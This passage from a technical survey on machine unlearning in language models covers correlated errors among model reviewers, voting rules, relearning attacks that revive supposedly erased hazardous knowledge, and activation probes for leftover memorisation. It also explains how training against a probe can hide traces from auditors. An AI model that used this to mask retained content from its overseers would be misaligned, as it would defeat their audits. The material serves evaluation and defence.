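None of these studies had models choose what to unlearn. The models answered questions or judged claims they were given, whereas a model choosing what to unlearn is asked for everything it knows and has to think of the items itself. Models trained on similar conversations may have similar habits about what to mention, so their lists could overlap more than their answers do. The lists could also overlap less, because open questions leave more room for variation, and nobody seems to have measured which happens.

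### Adding more reviewers

With three or more reviewers, the correlation between each pair isn't enough to tell how much every one of them misses. Suppose reviewers X, Y and Z check four facts, and consider two possible patterns of misses.

| Fact | Pattern A: missed by | Pattern B: missed by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Nobody |
| 2 | Y | X and Y |
| 3 | Z | X and Z |
| 4 | X, Y and Z | Y and Z |

In both patterns, each reviewer misses two facts and each pair shares exactly one miss, as independent reviewers would on average, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But in pattern A no reviewer finds fact 4, while in pattern B each fact is found by at least one reviewer.

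Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved this point in general and then measured it with 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of language models predicted only 2.3%. Because 17 problems is a small number, the 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even its lower end is above the prediction.

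A hiring simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues is closer to the problem of selecting what to unlearn. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%, expected if the rankings had been independent. If 20 models each picked facts to unlearn in this way, combining their choices would still omit any fact they all ranked low.

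Shared errors also reduce what a vote is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. For $k$ judges with average correlation $\bar{r}$, the equivalent number of independent votes is

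$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Adding more judges with this correlation can never make a panel worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly increased the correlation. Panels of ten people, simulated from the human answers, were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on Kohli's three datasets, so people's errors also overlapped, but less than the models' did.

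Gorbett and colleagues tried to detect shared errors without outside labels by pairing each claim with its opposite. A reviewer that agrees both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72 must be wrong about one of them, even if nobody knows which. But a reviewer that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one doesn't contradict itself. Gorbett and colleagues prove that verdicts alone cannot distinguish two reviewers that make this mistake together from two that are right. A pair of models that consistently judged medical details to be harmless would pass the test.

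### One flag or a majority

A group also needs a rule for combining its members' judgements. Taking the union puts a fact on the list if any reviewer flags it, which reduces omissions but collects everyone's false inclusions. A majority vote, which requires more than half of the reviewers to flag a fact, reduces false inclusions but omits more facts that belong on the list.

Suppose a model holds 1,000 facts it should unlearn, 100 of them about health, and 2,000 it should keep. Each of three reviewers flags 80% of the 900 non-health facts to unlearn and wrongly flags 5% of the facts to keep. Only one reviewer treats health as relevant, and it flags 80% of the 100 health facts. The other two flag none of them. Apart from this shared gap, the reviewers make errors independently.

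| Rule | Other targets flagged, out of 900 | Health facts flagged, out of 100 | Harmless facts flagged, out of 2,000 | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer without health | 720 | 0 | 100 | 72% | 88% |
| Union of three | 893 | 80 | 285 | 97% | 77% |
| Majority of three | 806 | 0 | 15 | 81% | 98% |

The majority vote beats the single reviewer on both coverage and precision, but it discards every health fact because only one reviewer ever flags them. A developer who looked only at the two overall scores might not notice the loss. The union of the reviewers' flags recovers most of the health facts but also flags 285 harmless facts.

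A majority vote can discard correct answers that some of the models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small judges beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

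*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule between the two. In the study, 14 language models judged feedback on 366 faulty programs written by school pupils. Most models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four of the 14 votes were enough to reject an item, the panel rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. It still accepted more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback, and the researchers needed human labels to choose the threshold of four.

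The union is the better starting point for finding blind spots, because a later check can remove a false inclusion but can't restore something nobody proposed. That check should depend on whether an item falls under the request, not on how many reviewers flagged it. People can help with the check. In McAleese and colleagues' study, people working with a critic model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer.

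A classifier can also narrow what gets removed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained on data from which filters had removed hazardous text. In the final stage of pre-training, a list of blocked terms alone removed 9.36% of documents. When a trained classifier reviewed the flagged documents, it cleared almost half of them, which lowered the share removed to 4.96%. But a dangerous document that used none of the blocked terms would never reach the classifier.

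### Why copies of one model add little

Researchers met the problem of similar reviewers long before they used language models as judges. In semi-supervised learning, where a network often trains on its own pseudo-labels, *Mean teachers are better role models* (2017) gave the labelling to a second network. A student network trains in the usual way, while a teacher supplies its targets. The teacher's weights $\theta'$ are a running average of the student's weights $\theta$:

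$$\theta'_t = \alpha\,\theta'_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_t$$

Averaging smooths out random changes between steps, and it improved the student's accuracy. But the teacher learns only from the student. If the student stops changing and $\alpha$ is 0.99, the distance between their weights shrinks by 1% at each step, so less than 1% of it is left after 500 steps. *Dual Student* (2019) confirmed that the teacher's weights converge on the student's, and argued that a teacher is likely to accumulate its student's biased predictions instead of correcting them. The paper replaced the teacher with another student that started from different weights.

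*Co-teaching* (2018) used two networks to learn from data with wrong labels. Networks tend to learn correct labels before they memorise incorrect ones, so an example with a low error early in training is probably labelled correctly. Each network picks out its low-error examples and passes them to the other to train on. As *Robust Collaborative Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) explains, this exchange offsets the bias that builds up when one network selects its own examples.

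The benefit of co-teaching fades as the two networks become alike. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) observed in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* that the networks gradually reach a consensus, after which co-teaching amounts to self-training again. To delay this, they trained only on examples about which the networks still disagreed. This kept the networks different for longer, but it excluded every example that both got wrong in the same way.

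Copies of a language model have the same limitation. Two samples from one model can differ by chance, which is why CONFS takes five, but they come from the same weights, so a systematic gap will probably appear in both. Training the model again from a different random seed changes the weights but not the data or the method. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the seed, the prompt style or even the model family did not eliminate shared errors, and that its ten judges were equivalent to only 3.5 independent ones. In unlearning, an averaged copy would probably keep the original model's blind spots, as a frozen copy would.

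### Outsiders also choose badly

An outside selector can produce a poor result even with complete access to the relevant text. Jha and colleagues tested this with CLEANSLATE, their August 2026 benchmark of 4,616 popular songs and 50 books. For each of six models, they chose 50 works that the model could reproduce and asked for their removal. They counted a passage as reproducible if the model, given 100 characters, had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the next 100 exactly.

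Three of the selectors searched the training text for material that matched the requested works. Two ranked passages by the words they shared with a work, and the other looked for exact matches. The researchers gave a fourth selector an unfair advantage by filling its forget set with the passages they would later use as the test. The table gives averages over the six models after unlearning with SimNPO, a simplified form of negative preference optimisation.

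| Source of the forget set | Fall in reproducible passages, requested works | Fall in reproducible passages, other works |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words, pre-training text | 21.4% | 23.4% |
| Shared words, later training text | 20.5% | 26.1% |
| Exact matches, later training text | 21.6% | 26.2% |
| The test passages themselves | 99.4% | 86.3% |

With all three searches, the models lost slightly more of the works that nobody had asked to remove than of those on the list. The unlearning method was partly responsible for the poor forgetting. When Jha and colleagues reused the first search's forget sets on three of the models with UNDIAL instead of SimNPO, the fall in requested passages rose from 10.5% to 98.2%, but the fall in passages from other works also rose, from 18.7% to 83.5%. The same list can therefore look nearly useless or nearly complete depending on the method, and no combination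 of search and method was selective.

The cheating selector is the more informative case because its list had no omissions or false inclusions by the test's measure, yet the model still lost most of the other passages it could reproduce. Jha and colleagues suggest that works share supporting text in the training data, since songs borrow phrases from one another and from older sources. For instance, one song by The Weeknd quotes a poem from 1910.

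Another possibility is that unlearning weakened the general ability to recite text word for word. With UNDIAL and the test passages, three models lost 84.1% of the other works' reproducible passages, but their average score on general tests of reasoning, mathematics and reading hardly changed. This would resemble the Enron experiment, in which unlearning some people's email addresses seems to have stopped the model from giving anyone's. If unlearning did weaken this ability, a better critic would not have prevented the damage, because the list was already right.

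## Can held-out probes show what was missed?

Extra critics can add targets to a list, but a developer can't use the list's length or the critics' agreement to judge how much is still missing. To measure that, the developer needs a held-out probe, which is a probe or set of test items that played no part in choosing or removing the targets. Developers can hold out individual items, the training of the probe, or a whole kind of content, and each choice lets them test something different.

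| What the developer holds out | If the test finds the content | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Some forget-set items, kept from the probe's training | Erasure failed, and the probe is not just repeating its training data | This probe can't read these items, though another might |
| The probe itself, trained afresh after unlearning | The content survived, whatever earlier probes showed | Probes of this type can't read it |
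| A kind of content, kept from the selector | If the selector's list lacks it, the selector omitted it and forgetting did not fully spread to it | The selector named it, forgetting spread to it, or the model never held it |

Only the last of these can reveal a blind spot. For the woman who wants ten facts removed, someone would have to write questions about her health without seeing the model's list, check that the original model can answer them, and ask them again after unlearning. If the update never touched her diagnosis, the model will probably still answer, so no classifier is needed. Probes and recovery tests matter when the model has stopped answering but may still hold the fact. For example, the unlisted Enron records looked forgotten until further training brought many of them back.

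### Testing with facts kept back

The standard recovery test dates from 2024. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, collected facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They had a model unlearn all of them, retrained it on four-fifths of them (the set $T$) and tested it on the remaining fifth ($V$). Since $T$ gives no clue to $V$, any fact in $V$ that comes back must have been in the model all along. Their measure is

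$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model, after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model, after retraining on } T}$$

For facts learned in pre-training, the rate was at least 88% with every method tested. For invented birthdays that the model learned in fine-tuning, it was below 35% with two of three methods. Fictitious-author benchmarks such as TOFU also rely on fine-tuning, so they may make unlearning look more durable than it is.

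The test is valid only if $T$ gives no clue to $V$. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on some multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, although it had no earlier knowledge to recover. Searching for a prompt that revives lost knowledge can have the same effect. Feng and colleagues estimate that a 100-token prompt can carry about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the 1,430 or so needed to spell out the answers such a prompt seemed to recover. A recovery test therefore needs a control model that never learned the facts. Deeb and Roger ran such a control for the birthdays, and its accuracy reached at most 31.2%.

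In a 2026 successor, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues used the same split on Llama-3.1-8B. They found that unlearning mostly shifts a model's representations along the few directions in which the forget texts vary most, and that retraining easily reverses those shifts. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), leaves those directions out of the unlearning loss. They combined it with CIR, which removes common directions from each update, and with a loss that pushes the outputs of the model's MLP blocks away from their original directions. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6% and guessing scores 25%.

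| Method | After unlearning | After the recovery test |
|---|---|---|
| Representation misdirection | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Representation misdirection with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| MLP loss with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP loss with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Adjusted for guessing, the accuracy of the model unlearned by representation misdirection rose from 11% of the original model's to 91%. With the method that held up best, it rose from 3% to 20%. A developer who chose the method with the lowest score right after unlearning would have chosen a different one.

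Deeb and Roger warn that their test could fail if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, because undoing the hiding of $T$ would then not reveal $V$. The improvement with MCU could reflect either real removal or this kind of hiding, because MCU shifts the changes towards directions specific to individual texts, which is roughly what separate hiding would look like. Xiao and colleagues themselves recommend combining robust unlearning with independent audits.

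Since $V$ comes from the forget set, this test can detect facts that unlearning failed to erase, but not facts that the selector left out. A developer could adapt it by filling $V$ with omitted facts that the edited model no longer answers. If retraining on $T$ brought them back, forgetting had not really spread to those facts, and the model had only suppressed them. This would work better for separate facts than for skills. Deeb and Roger point out that for a capability such as coding, it is hard to find a $T$ that doesn't help the model with $V$, and the steps of a hazardous procedure probably have the same problem.

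### Reading a passage the probe has never seen

A developer can look for traces of the content in the model's activations instead of retraining it. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) looked for a trace common to everything a model has memorised. A probe can easily separate one memorised text from one other text by their words alone. Rupa and Andy therefore trained theirs on several memorised passages, including software licences and the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum", each paired with a paraphrase in the same style. They then tested it on a pair held out of training.

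They compared the result with two nulls, which show how well a probe does when there is no memory to find. In one, they shuffled the training labels. In the other, the probe had to distinguish two paraphrases of each passage, neither of them memorised. This second null measures how easily a probe can separate similar texts for reasons unrelated to memory, and they subtract it:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy (memorised or paraphrase)} - \text{accuracy (one paraphrase or another)}$$

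In the last layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the accuracies were 0.992 and 0.455, a gap of 0.537. Averaged over layers, the gap was +0.35 for Pythia-70M, +0.19 for GPT-2 Medium and +0.30 for Mistral-7B.

Part of that gap does not come from memory. An untrained Pythia-70M with random weights had an average gap of +0.19, compared with +0.32 for the trained model on the same passages. The late layers give better evidence of memory, because the untrained model's gap fell to −0.04 there while the trained model's was still +0.24.

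Rupa and Andy then tried five published unlearning methods on a tiny transformer that had memorised one sentence. Four of them stopped it from reciting the sentence, and all five left the probe's accuracy at 1.000. That accuracy shows little, because there is no second memorised sentence to test the probe on, and Rupa and Andy say the score is saturated by construction in this set-up.

Their test with nine memorised strings is more convincing. They took a model that had memorised all nine and trained it to imitate a "teacher" that had memorised none. The probability of its reciting a string fell from 0.98 to about 0.00003, so it behaved like the teacher. But in one layer the probe was 92% accurate on this model and only 59% accurate on the teacher. The comparison works because the teacher shows how accurate the probe would be on a model that never learned the strings. *Erased, but Not Gone*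 (2026) likewise argues for judging an unlearned model against one retrained without the forget data.

Such traces seem to matter in practice. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found strong positive correlations between the knowledge left in a model's representations and the success of attacks meant to expose it. A probe that detects leftover knowledge is therefore a useful warning, even when the model's answers don't reveal any.

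A negative reading is much harder to interpret, especially for a new kind of content. Rupa and Andy trained Pythia-70M on a secret until the model could recite it, then applied the probe they had trained on licences and other text memorised in pre-training. The probe scored 0.500 in every layer but one, where it scored 0.521. It could therefore detect an unfamiliar licence but not a sentence the model had memorised in a different way. Similarly, a probe trained on a woman's address and schools might generalise to another school but miss her diagnosis.

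### When the probe becomes the training target

Rupa and Andy also turned their probe into an unlearning method, called probe-geometry alignment. It takes the direction $\hat{w}$ that the probe reads in each layer and penalises any difference along it between the activations of a memorised passage and its paraphrase:

$$\left(\hat{w}^{\top}\left(h_{\text{memorised}} - h_{\text{paraphrase}}\right)\right)^2$$

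Training refits the direction $\hat{w}$ every 25 steps because it moves as the model changes. On Pythia-70M, the method suppressed recitation more than training the model to say it didn't know, and it damaged general performance less.

A fresh probe then got every held-out passage wrong in the last layer. An auditor could easily take an accuracy of zero for complete erasure, but a probe that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because anyone can reverse its answers. Rupa and Andy therefore report

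$$\text{acc}^{\pm} = \max(\text{acc},\, 1 - \text{acc})$$

which turns 0 into 1. On the small transformer, it turned an accuracy of 0.189 into 0.811.

In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), a reasoning model's activations were projected onto the direction that had separated two conditions before unlearning. In a late layer, the average for one condition moved from +176 before unlearning to −171 after it. Newly trained probes still distinguished the conditions with 93% to 99% accuracy, so the information was still there, but the old direction now gave a reversed reading.

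Rupa and Andy's accuracy of zero is harder to interpret, because testing on one pair at a time can produce it even if the passages share no common trace. Suppose that after alignment, three memorised passages differ from their paraphrases by +2, −1 and −1 along some direction, so the differences sum to zero. A probe trained on the last two predicts a negative difference and gets the first wrong. A probe trained on +2 and −1 predicts a positive difference and gets the remaining passage wrong. Accuracy is 0 and corrected accuracy is 1, but the probes have learned nothing that would help with a fourth passage. Testing on passages that alignment never used would show which explanation is right.

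The correction also inflates the score of a probe that is only guessing. With seven passages, random guesses have an average accuracy of 0.5, but the larger of the accuracy and its complement averages 0.656. A corrected score therefore needs a permutation null. The auditor shuffles the labels many times, recalculates the corrected score each time, and checks whether the real score beats at least 95% of the shuffled ones. For the best of five layers in Pythia-70M, the threshold was 0.929. A single layer would have a lower threshold, but the unedited model scored only 0.929 in its last layer. Three of the four earlier unlearning methods left that score unchanged, which is fairly weak evidence that a trace remained.

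Even when alignment succeeds, it constrains only what the training probe measures. Rupa and Andy aligned the activations at the final token, but a new probe that averaged over all tokens still reached 0.91 to 0.96 accuracy in the middle layers. When they included that average in the training, the same type of probe fell to between 0.55 and 0.57, but the best nonlinear classifier still reached 0.79. Earlier attempts to remove information about a writer's gender or age through adversarial training failed in much the same way.

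Training against a probe can still help. Reisizadeh and colleagues train a model against answer-generating decoders at several layers at once, then evaluate it with other tests. After retraining on a small part of the news articles it was meant to forget, the model reproduced 61% less of their wording than a model unlearned with a method designed to resist retraining. The improvement on factual knowledge was smaller, at 19%. Because the decoders guided the training, these tests are better evidence than the decoders' own scores would have been.

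### Deletions that a test cannot detect

A test can also fail to detect that content has been removed. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 image models, starting from a network already trained on the ImageNet photo collection. For many of the models, they left one chosen photograph out of this further training, so they knew for certain what was missing. They then used a membership test, which estimates whether an example was in the training data, to see which deletions it could detect.

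The test missed many genuine deletions. Among the photographs of pets, it needed 36 dimensions of the model's activations to detect the absence of a Great Pyrenees and 256 to detect the absence of a cocker spaniel. It never detected the absence of an American bulldog. Adding dimensions did not always help, because the cocker spaniel test produced too many false alarms with 384 or more. Each case rests on a single retrained model, so these examples do not establish error rates.

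Failing to notice a deletion is the opposite of overlooking what is left, but both can happen when a fact makes no difference to whatever the test measures. Luo and colleagues prove how much a test must measure to check many deletions separately. Suppose there are $n$ possible targets, each with its own linear score. When the developer deletes a target, its score should be at least $a$, and when they delete any other target it should stay between $-b$ and $b$. Let $\rho = b/a$, so a smaller $\rho$ means less confusion between targets. If the scores all draw on measurements with $r$ independent directions, then

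$$r \ge \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho^2}$$

The proof puts the scores in an $n \times n$ table and rescales each column so that every diagonal entry is 1 and every other entry is at most $\rho$ in size. The diagonal then adds up to $n$. For any table of rank $r$, the square of that sum is at most $r$ times the sum of all the squared entries, so

$$n^2 \le r\left(n + n(n-1)\rho^2\right)$$

and dividing gives the bound. With 1,000 targets and $\rho = 0.1$, it is 1,000/10.99, or about 91 independent directions. With $\rho = 0.5$ it is only four. A single overall score has $r = 1$, which forces $\rho$ to be at least 1, so it can't show which of several facts has gone.

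91 is small compared with the thousands of activation dimensions in most language models. But the bound is a minimum, and having enough directions doesn't ensure that they are the right ones. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues trained models on 256 combinations of 16 colours and 16 shapes, leaving out one combination at a time. Counting the colours and shapes in a model's output separately did not reliably detect any of the 256 deletions, but counting combinations in the same output detected all of them. Similarly, an auditor who separately measured how much a model says about a woman and about illness could miss her diagnosis.

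A partial deletion can also pass for a complete one. Luo and colleagues considered requests to delete two records out of 16, and looked for scores that stayed below 25% of their full value whenever the wrong pair was deleted. They could find such scores for all 120 possible pairs when the wrong deletions included neither requested record, but for none when the wrong deletions could include one of them. To check that all the requested data has been deleted, a developer should therefore also try the test on models that have lost only part of it.

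To detect more deletions, Luo and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to expand the activations into a much larger set of features. With the largest autoencoder, they detected more deletions than with the raw activations in all four combinations of model and data. But they fit the autoencoder to the original model and then freeze it, so the test may miss changes to content that its features represent poorly.

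### Different tests of the same erasure

Developers can also reach opposite conclusions about the same edited model by testing it in different ways. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) studied image generators that had supposedly lost concepts such as a kind of object or an artist's style. The table shows how often a classifier still found the erased concept in the pictures, for three of the seven erasure methods they tested.

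| Test | Task Vector | RECE | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept by name | 2.2% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Searching for a new internal code for the concept | 6.2% | 58.2% | 6.3% |
| Searching for a prompt that evokes it | 10.3% | 7.2% | 3.7% |
| Finishing a picture that the original model began | 6.1% | 45.4% | 21.2% |
| Adding noise while the picture forms | 11.0% | 13.0% | 1.1% |

RECE does better than Task Vector when the test searches for a prompt, but far worse when it searches for an internal code. STEREO looks nearly perfect when the test adds noise, but the concept returns in about a fifth of the pictures that the original model started.

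The disagreement was widest when the generator had to fill in a missing part of a picture. Task Vector's figure rose to 66.8%, close to the unedited model's 77.7%. But the classifier judged the whole picture, including the part that already showed the concept, so much of the 66.8% may not come from the generator. The same objection applies, to a lesser extent, when the generator finishes another model's picture. Each result needs a comparison with a model that never had the concept, because more of the content is detected when the test itself supplies more of it.

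### Reserving items and probes

A developer who wants to find omissions should set aside four groups of items before the selector begins.

| Reserved group | Example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Facts to remove, of every kind the request covers | The woman's diagnosis | Whether the selector named them, and whether they survived |
| Similar facts to keep | A public figure's illness | Whether an apparent success is really damage to all such facts |
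| Unrelated material | School mathematics | Whether the model has become worse in general |
| Facts the model never learned | An invented person's illness | Whether a recovery test teaches the answers |

Facts similar to the unlearning targets are easy to neglect. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, used representation misdirection to remove hazardous knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity rose about ten-thousandfold on the hazardous text and did not change on general text. But it also rose about a hundredfold on text the model should have kept from the same fields, which a check on general text alone would have missed.

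Each kind of content needs enough held-out items of its own. If the model still holds 5% of the facts of one kind, a random sample of 60 will miss all of them about 5% of the time ($0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$). Spreading 60 items evenly over ten kinds would leave six for health, and if the model still held a quarter of the health facts, a sample of six would miss all of them about 18% of the time. Few people have 60 medical facts to hold out, so a test for a single person should use every fact available. A study of the method itself could pool facts about many people.

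Somebody who has not seen the selector's list should choose the probe items. For a privacy request, that could be the person whose information is being removed, and for hazardous biology, a specialist. A language model can suggest other kinds of items, but it should not be the selector or a closely related model. The tester should check what the original model knows by asking each question in several ways, so that facts the model knows but has trouble recalling are not discarded.

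The reserved facts are kept out of the selector's instructions and the tuning of the unlearning method, but the selector can still flag them on its own. The share of them it flags estimates its coverage, and the share the model retains after unlearning estimates how much is left. In the invented loop, if 100 of the 1,000 facts were randomly reserved, about 11 of those would remain after three rounds, when the selector could flag only six facts in the entire model.

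Testers should refit probes after every edit, because an edit can move or reverse the directions the probes read. They should train several types of probe on each version of the model and test them on items used in neither the probes' training nor the unlearning. They should then compare the results with those from probes trained on shuffled labels and, where possible, from probes trained on a model that never learned the content. Retraining a large model for this comparison is too expensive, but developers can make it with a small model or with facts added in fine-tuning.

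Once a probe has guided training, its result no longer shows what the model holds, because training has rewarded the model for changing that result. Reserved items also become less informative once the developer acts on their results. If a test reveals a diagnosis and the developer adds it to the forget set, retesting the diagnosis shows whether that fact has gone but doesn't check for other omissions. Using reserved items to choose between models can also make the chosen model look better than it is. Suppose that 20 edited models each still hold 10% of a kind of content. Each has about a 5% chance of revealing no more than two of 60 reserved items. If their results are independent, there is about a 66% chance that at least one model does this, and the developer would pick that model. Each round therefore needs a new batch of items, with one batch kept for the final version and used once.

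No reserve of held-out probes can cover a harm that nobody thought to label. If neither the woman, the specialist nor the models helping them identify that her weekly timetable reveals her treatment, nobody will write a question about it or train a probe to find it. Comparing all of a model's features before and after unlearning would not expose the omission either, because a fact that unlearning missed may leave those features unchanged.
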